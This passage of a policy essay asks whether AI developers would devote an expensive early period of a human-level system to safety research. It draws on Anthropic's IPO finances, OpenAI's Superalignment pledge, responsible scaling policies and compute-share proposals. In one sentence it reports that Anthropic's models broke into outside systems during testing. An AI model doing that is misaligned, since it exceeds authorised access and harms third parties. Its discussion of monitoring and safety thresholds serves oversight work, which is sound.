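The same models show when a developer would put safety first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader is completely safe once its lead is at least as large as its enmity. Jensen and colleagues get almost complete safety when one firm's advantage is too large for anyone to challenge. Fudenberg and Koh's leader can stop and wait. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two cuts capability research from 50 to 11 per cent of compute. In the example, a lead of 12 months would let the developer put all the effort it would have spent on cutting costs into safety for 11 months and still reach parity first.

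A long lead makes this possible but doesn't make it likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume no penalty for finishing later, and Gan applies only a small monthly discount, but a real developer loses sales. If a month of mass sales is worth up to $500 million, as in the earlier example of a job priced at $100 an hour, and the developer's own work accounts for 40 per cent of progress, each month of diverted effort costs up to $200 million even when no rival is close. A long lead removes only the further risk of losing those customers to someone else.

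The developer also has to know that its lead is long. Benchmarks cover only the models that rivals have released, and a rival could be testing a much better one. A developer that is 12 months ahead but fears its lead is only four months would be wise to act as if it were four, and the other eight months would then do nothing for safety.

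## What investors expect

When a developer gives up sales to make time for safety research, its investors lose money too, and they could push it to build a system it can sell. Shareholders may have paid a price that makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. Suppliers may hold contracts that require the developer to pay for chips even if it has no customers to use them. And a model that costs nearly as much to run as it earns leaves little profit.

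Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because it recently had to publish them. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, added third-quarter results on 2 November, and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

### A share price that assumes growth

Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*. The $83 price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is 18 or 19 times its annualised revenue, which The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) puts at $81 billion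 at the end of October.

Investors who pay such a multiple expect much larger profits later, so delay is expensive for them. Suppose they want a return of 12 per cent a year. If a pause pushed all of the company's future profits back by a year, those profits would be worth about 11 per cent less today, a loss of $160 billion, even if the company lost no customers to rivals. A month's delay would cost about $14 billion. These figures overstate the loss, since existing products would still sell during the pause. But by the same arithmetic, cost reduction is worth more to shareholders for every month it brings mass sales forward.

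Anthropic's revenue also depends on releasing new models often. More than 80 per cent of last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that stopped releasing models would therefore probably lose revenue, and investors had already reacted when growth only slowed. Yeni Şafak reports that the expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, as quarterly growth dropped from 145 per cent to 45 per cent.

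Still, investors paid more than the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic first asked, two months after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. They may doubt that Anthropic will slow down much, or think a careful company is worth more.

### What remains after serving customers

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The figures for training, research and internal use are its own estimates.

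| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share of revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |

Halving the cost of serving Claude, Anthropic's model family, in the first half of 2026 would have saved $1.19 billion and raised the amount left from each dollar of revenue from 85 cents to 93. A year earlier, the same halving would have raised it from 12 cents to 56. Investors therefore gain most from cost reduction when a model's revenue barely covers the cost of serving it. A human-level system that cost more than the workers it could replace would lose money on most jobs, which would put it in a worse position than Claude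 was in 2025.

Part of the improvement since 2025 came from Anthropic having more demand than compute, so nearly all the capacity it gave to customers earned money. It warns that margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. Something like this may have begun in the third quarter. Revenue rose 47 per cent to $16.96 billion, but The Business Times reports that revenue per dollar of compute fell, and a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million.

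The much larger net losses in the headlines are a poor measure of the cost of running models. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half, but its operating loss was $693 million. Convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares, accounted for $72.4 billion of the net loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that these notes become more valuable as the company does, and that accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss.

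At most 27 per cent of the compute spending went on serving paying customers. Investors are already funding a company that spends about two thirds of its compute on other work, which is evidence that they do not insist on immediate sales. But they expect much of that work to produce the next model, and it can include making models cheaper to run. Their patience with research in general does not show that they would be as patient with research that delays a product.

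### Compute that Anthropic must pay for anyway

Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion by 2033, regardless of how much capacity it uses. Its income is much less certain. According to The Indian Express (2026), about 80 per cent of revenue in the first half came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic tells investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Amodei said on a podcast early this year that a company could go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold yearly growth but grew only fivefold.

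These contracts put pressure on Anthropic to raise cash. If it needs more revenue to pay next year's bills, it has a strong reason to use its chips and engineers on whatever customers will buy soonest. The contracts don't make safety tests on idle chips more expensive, since Anthropic owes the money anyway.

Published totals for these commitments differ by more than a factor of three. Some leave out leases or contracts that Anthropic can cancel, and others predate its latest deals. The $518 billion in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), for instance, comes from a draft that Reuters saw in September.

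| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases at the end of June, without equipment leases | Tom's Hardware |
| $321 billion | Leases signed by the end of June that had not yet begun | Hindustan Times |
| $417 billion | Commitments made since the end of 2025 | Hindustan Times |
| $518 billion | Cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in the September draft | Business Standard |
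| $782–807 billion | Deals named in the October filing, including estimates and contracts that Anthropic can cancel | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the amended filing | The Tech Portal |

The first two rows total $587 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has signed about $245 billion of new minimums since June, including leases, which brings the total to $832 billion if nothing overlaps. Leases and recent contracts therefore explain most of the gap between the lowest and highest totals. Mint (2026) gives a slightly higher total, $900.9 billion, and adds $150 billion to $175 billion for deals without fixed amounts.

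The largest contract that Anthropic can easily leave is with SpaceXAI, for up to $120.5 billion. Either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027.

### How long the cash would last

The timing of Anthropic's payments matters more than the total. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, with about as much again due by 2045. After the first year, that averages roughly $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, well above current revenue.

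It also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A share sale raised about $79 billion and a private sale to other firms raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to about $237 billion.

To estimate how much longer this would make investors willing to wait, suppose that partner fees and marketing continue to take a fifth of revenue, and that staff and other costs stay near $10 billion a year, roughly their level in the first half of 2026.

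| Annual revenue from now on | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|
| Stays at $81 billion | Until about the end of 2030 |
| Falls at once to half of that | About three years |
| Falls to nothing | A little over two years |

Anthropic could pay its bills without any revenue through a 24-month expensive period, as in the earlier example of a $10,000-an-hour system, although this calculation leaves out interest, tax and new contracts. Its older models would also keep earning something. The contracts would therefore not force it to rush a system to market in the first year, which gives some support to Amodei's claim, in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, that the listing strengthens the company's resolve.

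Lenders and suppliers would react long before a developer ran out of cash. Google has promised Anthropic another $20 billion if it meets performance targets, and Amazon's further $15 billion also has conditions. Some of Anthropic's chips belong to companies that borrow to buy them and rent them out, and the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. If Anthropic's revenue stalled, that kind of borrowing would probably become more expensive or stop. Planned capacity might then never arrive, and a developer in that position could fall behind its rivals even if it survived.

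### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave no figure for its spending on safety research in the September draft. Anthropic also does not disclose in the public filing how it divides its shared pool of compute between training, research and customers. The best available clue is still the figure of about 6 per cent of research compute in one sample week.

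If that share were typical and applied to the $5.93 billion spent on training, research and internal use, safety research would have used about $360 million of compute in the first half of the year, or about 2 per cent of revenue. The estimate is rough because one week may not be representative and some internal use of Claude is not research. It also excludes safety staff's pay.

Enforcing its own rules could cost Anthropic revenue. The company estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of $33.24 billion, several times the estimated compute bill for safety research over the same months. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them. But some were probably rival laboratories training their own models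 on Claude's answers, as Mint suggests, so blocking them would also protect its business.

Anthropic is more open about how safety work could put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to Yeni Şafak, it warns that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals that do not limit themselves in the same way. It calls its safety efforts resource-intensive and their return uncertain, and it describes frequent, overlapping releases as part of staying at the frontier. It also discloses that it delayed the initial training of one model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. An investor could reasonably conclude that the company will sometimes accept a delay but considers a long one dangerous to the business.

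The blogger thezvi reads the whole document more harshly, saying that Anthropic plays down how much it would pay for safety and that it tells investors it will lose to rivals unless its models can improve their successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton business school, who says the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

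Both readings rely heavily on text that companies write partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A firm can list every way that pursuing safety or neglecting it could hurt profits without revealing which it would choose. The plans for releases and compute are better evidence because Anthropic has already signed contracts based on them.

### OpenAI has published less

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), but has since postponed it until at least next year. US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, and OpenAI has not yet published its prospectus. Any figure for its revenue, cash burn or planned compute spending is therefore unaudited, whether it comes from the company or from unnamed sources in the press. Without audited accounts, outsiders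 cannot repeat the calculation above for OpenAI, or tell whether it could afford to leave a system expensive for longer than Anthropic could.

OpenAI's postponement of its listing is some evidence about what investors will accept. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company delayed to address safety concerns. Yeni Şafak gives a more commercial motive, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. If Altman is right, OpenAI put off a chance to raise a very large sum for the sake of safety, and its existing investors accepted this. But they may have agreed easily because OpenAI can still list next year, whereas a delay that let a rival take the mass market would be much harder to reverse.

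A private company also does not have to publish quarterly results, so one weak quarter attracts less attention, but its investors still expect returns. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, Altman warned that the race between developers could encourage excessive risk-taking, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026).

### Who could choose safety over returns

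Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders on most matters, because the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. Any four of them can decide how to use it. They could delay a product and keep control even if the share price fell. This protection should last for years. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, it begins to lapse only if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, and a 450-day transition then follows.

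The founders' control protects safety research only if the founders want to protect it, and it would also let them hurry against the wishes of cautious shareholders. Business Today reports that each would keep shares worth more than $18 billion after the sale, at the top of the first price range. A 10 per cent fall in the price would then cost each of them about $1.8 billion on paper. This gives them a financial motive to protect the share price, but the motive is weaker because they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and because each can sell or give away up to 98 per cent without losing a vote.

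The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate check. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they elect four of the seven directors. That majority could question a release that the founders wanted, or support a delay that investors disliked. But thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and regards it as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Many employees also own shares. The trustees would also depend on the company's staff to tell them that a system was unsafe.

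Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount. The status gives directors a legal defence if shareholders complain that a safety delay cost them money, but it does not specify how much weight to give each side. Delaware law lets shareholders, but not the general public, sue over the balance directors strike. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that Anthropic tells investors it cannot assure them it will achieve its purpose.

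None of these arrangements binds a lender, a supplier or a customer. The founders, trustees and directors could all agree to leave a human-level system expensive for a year while researchers studied it, but Anthropic would still have to pay Google. The legal structure lets Anthropic choose safety only for as long as it has enough cash to pay its bills.

### What an accident would cost shareholders

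Investors have their own reasons to want safe models. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question about misbehaving models is whether the companies can scale. Anthropic has already had to suspend some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after its models broke into outside systems, and it warns that a catastrophic incident could cause damage too large to insure. The Federal Trade Commission has also demanded information about the safety of Anthropic's products.

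A developer with shareholders has a good reason to prevent accidents that would lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a ban on sales. That incentive is weaker for the worst outcomes, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however much harm a system does to everyone else. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so that possibility gives an investor no reason to prefer one to the other. The share price could therefore fall sharply after a hacking incident and still contain almost no information about the risk of extinction.

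One company's caution cannot fully protect its shareholders. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business. Someone who owns shares only in Anthropic loses if it slows down alone and a rival takes its customers. An investor with large holdings in several developers would lose less, because some of those customers would move to another company in the same portfolio. That investor is also more exposed to an accident at any of them, and so has more reason to support a rule that applies to all developers.

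## What voluntary commitments require

A rule for every developer would take a government or an agreement among rivals. Until one exists, developers make promises, and a company could use one to decide in advance what it will do while its system is expensive. The promise would have to set aside compute or staff time for safety research, and apply while the system is still inside the company or on sale to only a few customers. Someone outside the company would need a way to check it, and the company would have to keep it even if its rivals promised nothing.

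None of the main commitments does all of this, and only one of them reserves any compute.

| Commitment | Set aside for safety research | Who checks | If rivals do not match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge, 2023 | 20% of the compute it then had, over four years | Nobody named | No exception |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No stated amount | Mostly each company | No exception |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to early 2026 | No stated amount, but a pause if safeguards were late | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic could lower its safeguards |
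| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | No stated amount; public goals that do not bind it | Mostly Anthropic | Stronger safeguards only with a clear lead |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Nothing | Outside evaluators | Anthropic committed to them on its own |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Nothing | Outside auditors and a board committee | No penalties for any company |

### A fifth of the compute

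In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this problem 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and then use large amounts of compute to run it on alignment. The pledge therefore reserved compute for much the same use of a human-level system that Ord later hoped for, and it did not depend on rivals or on a product launch.

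*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team of about 25 people never got the promised compute. They said OpenAI gave it far less than a fifth in its quarterly compute budgets, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

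The wording of the pledge made it easy to fall short. A source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, a manager could have given the team 1 per cent in the first year and said the promise was on schedule.

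The pledge also covered a fifth of a fixed amount, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute had doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for a frontier lab, that fifth would have been 5 per cent of the total after one year and a little over 1 per cent after two. It could have run only a few copies of a human-level AI researcher that needed far more inference than the models of 2023.

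OpenAI could defend itself by pointing out that it promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and that it said at the time it expected many teams to contribute. After the resignations, it moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, says this could work but grants that critics had good reason for doubt. However, safety compute is even harder to count when the people using it work in ordinary research teams.

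Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because staff talked. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their vested shares, and OpenAI at the time required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares under these agreements and was changing them. Still, a promise is weak if only insiders can check whether it was kept, and they take some risk in doing so.

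### Promises about danger

Most later commitments are about what a model can do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks, and to assess its models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The companies agreed to give this work sufficient resources but didn't specify an amount. Each company sets its own thresholds and mostly judges for itself whether a model has passed them.

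Anthropic had already published such a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI commentary, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Until early 2026, the policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

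A pause like that would have given safety researchers time only until the safeguards were ready. The rule itself would not have helped research that wasn't needed to get past the threshold, such as work on whether a model's good behaviour in tests will last. It is also unclear whether a pause would have stopped cost reduction, since training a smaller copy of an existing model doesn't create a more capable one.

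The promise also had an exception in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. They describe another weakness that Anthropic gave as a reason for changing the policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. That incentive would be stronger with a human-level system close to price parity, because a pause would also delay mass sales.

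### Restraint that depends on a lead

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It argues mainly that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore keeps its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do, but will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether Anthropic would now pause even if it could not keep its remaining unconditional promises.

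A developer also loses least from restraint when it has a long lead. A condition based on the size of the lead therefore requires stronger safeguards when the company can more easily adopt them, and relaxes when a rival is close and the pressure to neglect safety is greatest.

The policy has a procedure for that second case. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because a model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, a published assessment that Anthropic produces every three to six months. The lead matters here too, because the only developer with a human-level system cannot easily make this argument until a rival has a similar one.

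Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, comes closer to committing the company to research. At the threshold for AI that automates research and development, Anthropic plans to test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying its internal workings. It also plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, and make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to report them. This work would take substantial compute and staff time. But Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it doesn't specify a share of compute for them.

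That threshold also depends on price. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of 5. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress speeds up to about twice its earlier rate, for reasons that probably include automated research. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 mentioned only the speed of progress.

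Suppose Anthropic's researchers cost $150 an hour and a new system could do all their work for $10,000 an hour. That price would be far above the $750 limit. If it fell tenfold a year, it would reach the limit after 13 or 14 months, about eight months before it matched the researchers' pay. Before it reached the limit, unless progress had already sped up enough, Anthropic would not be committed to the safety measures that it attaches to this threshold, including an outside review of its risk reports. It might well choose to take them earlier. But in Gan's model, safety work is most valuable in those early months.

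The price condition makes sense if the worry is that automated research will speed up progress, because a company can run only a few copies of such an expensive system, but it makes less sense if the worry is what a single copy might do. Anthropic covers part of that danger under a separate threshold, with no price condition, for models that could sabotage the company's work.

### Letters, evaluators and auditors

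In a June 2026 post, Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*), but having that option does not commit anyone to using it.

In July, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees had asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. The signatories could pressure their employers, but most do not decide how those employers use their chips. They also implied, by appealing to the government, that they did not expect the companies to slow down without help.

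Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. According to Gan's summary, Amodei wants developers to use the extra time from slower development for safety research. He called for outside evaluators to work inside each company, for developers to coordinate their pace, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. After reading the October S-1, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would accept evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

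Evaluators inside a company could be useful while the system is expensive to run. They might see it months before the public did. If the company also showed them its compute records, they could report how much compute had gone to safety research, though the company would still choose the amount.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Gan, each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not require companies to publish the audits or limit the speed of development.

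Audits might make safety research more productive, for example by finding faults sooner, but Gan's model suggests that racing labs would offset part of the benefit. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept their pace, but only to 66 per cent because they would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their compute.

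### How a developer could keep its promises and still rush

Suppose the developer's system costs $10,000 an hour and needs 24 months to reach price parity at $100. The developer spends the first three months testing for dangerous abilities, installing classifiers against misuse and writing a risk report. It invites evaluators in, and its auditors find the controls in order. For the next 21 months it gives safety research 5 per cent of its compute and puts every engineer it can spare on distillation and serving software. It has then kept the Seoul commitments, followed the accord and done what Anthropic's current policy would ask of it in most circumstances. It could have cut the safety share to 1 per cent and still kept these commitments, provided that the tests and safeguards held up.

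This is possible because nearly all of these promises set a condition that a model must meet before the company goes further. Once the model meets that condition, the promise does not restrict how the company uses its chips. Cost reduction fits within these promises especially easily because it aims for a cheaper system, not a more capable one. If the original model has passed its tests, a distilled copy with the same or slightly lower ability will probably pass most of them too, though the developer should repeat them.

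The promises do protect safety work that a mass release needs, such as making a classifier reliable and cheap enough to run on every request. One of Anthropic's thresholds also covers models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A lower price would lead more people to rely on the system, so cost reduction could push it over that threshold without any gain in ability. The company would then have to explain more in its risk reports, but that is different from reserving compute for research.

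### Proposals that would divide the compute

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses, has proposed a more direct approach. As Gan describes it, developers would have to give a minimum share of their compute to safety research that outsiders can examine, and another to customers. The proposal also limits which model a developer may use for research and sets a monthly ceiling on risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that safety research must get at least 15 per cent of the developer's chips and customers at least 40. The remaining 45 per cent is for capability research, cost reduction and anything else the developer chooses. A developer in a hurry to reach price parity could still move chips into distillation, but once safety research was down to its minimum, they would have to come from capability research. Each month of safety research would no longer put the developer a month behind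 rivals under the same rule.

If few people can afford the new system, the developer would have to meet the minimum share for customers by running older models or by lowering the new system's price. It would then have another reason to cut costs.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a proposal Gan cites. A third of Anthropic's estimated spending on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be about $2 billion, compared with the earlier rough estimate of $360 million for safety research. In Gan's reference case, capability and safety research together use 55 per cent of a lab's compute, so giving a third of that to safety would raise its share of the lab's total compute from 5 to about 18 per cent. By Gan's formula, safety knowledge would then build up about 46 per cent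 faster.

A government would have to choose the minimum before anyone knew how productive the research would be. To test how much this uncertainty matters, Gan compared a constant share fixed in advance with the best constant share for someone who already knew the productivity. The share fixed in advance did almost as well in the cases tested, as long as safety work did not also advance capability. A constant share misses the benefit of starting high, but a rule could allow for this by setting a higher minimum in the first months after a developer has a new system.

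Safety researchers need more than compute. A developer could give them 15 per cent of its chips for work on last year's models and keep the new system for its own engineers. To prevent this, a rule would have to reserve a share of the new system's time for safety research. If a company could run 1,000 copies, a 15 per cent share would be 150 copies. The rule might also need to reserve some engineers' time.

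### What counts as safety research

A minimum share works only if someone can tell what counts toward it. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and count compute fairly easily, that they can monitor chips to verify compliance with rules about large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

It would not be easy to tell why a customer is running a long period of inference and then training a small model. The customer may be distilling the system, or may be a safety researcher who wants a cheap monitor. The researcher may have the system work through many problems, label the ones where it cheated, and train a smaller model to recognise cheating.

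Even someone who can read the code and talk to the staff may find it hard to separate safety research from other work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. A test of whether a model can work alone for a week provides evidence of danger, but capability researchers can also use it to measure their progress. Anthropic's work on cheaper classifiers would count as both safety research and cost reduction. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project accepts that legitimate safety research can advance capability.

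A company required to meet a minimum share would therefore have a reason to relabel work it already meant to do as safety research. Suppose a rule requires 20 per cent and half of what the company reports is product work. In Gan's formula, safety knowledge grows one and a half times as fast with a true share of 20 per cent as with 5 per cent, but only 1.2 times as fast with a true share of 10 per cent. Relabelling half of the compute would lose nearly three fifths of the gain over a 5 per cent share.

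If developers had to publish their safety research, outsiders could read what a company had done with its 20 per cent and better judge whether the work was informative about safety. This is probably the main attraction of asking for research that others can examine. But some findings, such as a new way to get past a safeguard, are dangerous to publish, and others would help rivals.

The share would be easiest to verify if it went to people outside the company. If a developer promises university researchers 5,000 hours on its system, they know whether they got them, and unlike OpenAI's Superalignment team, they can say so without risking their jobs. That would leave out work that only the developer's own staff can do, especially anything that requires training the system further. For that work, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals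 in its roadmap. A head count is easier to audit than the purpose of a training run, though a company can relabel staff as well as training runs.

### What promises can lead to

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that some of them become law. Williams and Freund say frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Companies had already shown that they could write such frameworks and work under them, which makes it harder to argue that a legal requirement would be impossible to meet. The signatories of the White House Accord also say it may make sense to turn their steps into laws or regulations over time.

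Promises also give outsiders something to measure a company against. Because OpenAI had named a figure, Kahn could report that it had fallen short. Anthropic's risk reports cover internal-only models if the company decides they are significantly more dangerous than its public ones, so the reports could alert people to a human-level system well before it was cheap enough to sell widely. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can match them at a similar cost. This lets one developer's improvement spread to another without a law.

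Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause as an excuse to lower their own standards without publishing more in return. They still prefer an honest, weaker policy to a strong one that nobody would follow. That seems right for a company that would not actually pause, but the public loses a warning. People would have noticed if Anthropic had stopped work under its old policy. A risk report in which the company admits to high risk but defends a release is unlikely to get the same attention.

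A law based on these commitments would probably have the same gap, which is a bigger limitation for how developers use an expensive period. Gan argues that writing the accord's controls and audits into law would make them binding but leave each lab free to choose its speed. Each lab could also still choose how much of its compute went to cost reduction. For a minimum safety share to become law in the same way, some developer probably has to adopt one first, with a clearer method of counting than OpenAI had in 2023.

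Rivals could also adopt a commitment together, but competition law would limit what they could agree on. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and distinguishes rules about safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. A pact to postpone cost reduction would be hard to classify, because it would slow research but its immediate effect would be to keep a valuable product expensive. Developers could more easily defend an agreement to each give safety research a fixed share of their compute and use the rest to compete freely on price.

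## What developers did with their most expensive models, 2024 to 2026

So far no developer has reserved a share of an expensive model for safety research. The nearest evidence is what OpenAI and Anthropic did between late 2024 and the end of 2026 with models that cost far more to run than their others. This is only a partial test because there are few cases, and most of these models were worth buying at their launch price, unlike a system in its expensive period. The reasons for each delay come mostly from the companies themselves, and neither has disclosed how many people or chips it assigned to safety work and to cost reduction for any one model.

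Outsiders can still see dates, prices and who had access. These help show whether a developer was responding to cost or danger, because the two call for different remedies. A developer that finds a model expensive to serve can charge more or ration its use. If it is worried about misuse, a higher price does little, and it has to choose its users or block some of their requests.

### A preview that cost more than a person

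OpenAI's o3 came closest to having an expensive period, though only on one kind of puzzle. OpenAI previewed this reasoning model on 20 December 2024, after the non-profit ARC Prize had tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The preview solved 75.7 per cent of them at about $20 a puzzle. With 172 times as much compute, it solved 87.5 per cent, at a cost that ARC Prize later put at about $4,500 a puzzle. People had done the same puzzles for about $5 each. A year later, ARC Prize measured GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5 per cent for $11.64 a puzzle. The cost of that level of performance had fallen almost 400-fold but was still about twice the cost of using a person.

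OpenAI used part of the wait much as Ord would have hoped, by inviting outside safety researchers on the day of the preview to apply for early access. Its release plans then changed, more for product reasons than for safety reasons. In February 2025 Altman said OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of selling it separately, but he reversed that decision in April. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and cut both prices by 80 per cent in June.

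OpenAI confirmed that the model it released was different from the one it had previewed and used less compute. ARC Prize repeated its test on the released model, which solved 53 per cent of the puzzles at its medium setting, for a small fraction of the preview model's cost.

A few days before o3's release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some people testing the model had less than a week, and the newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. They also complained that OpenAI often tested early versions of a model rather than the final one. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the tested versions were essentially the same as the released ones. METR, which also tested o3, said it did its evaluation in a relatively short time.

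Testers were short of time even though nearly four months passed between the preview and the release, probably because the cheaper model that people would use was ready only near the end. Researchers could learn about reasoning models in general from months with the expensive preview, but this could not replace testing the cheaper model. By the time that model was ready, the release date was close, and testing was one of the few steps left that OpenAI could shorten.

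### Expensive and open to anyone

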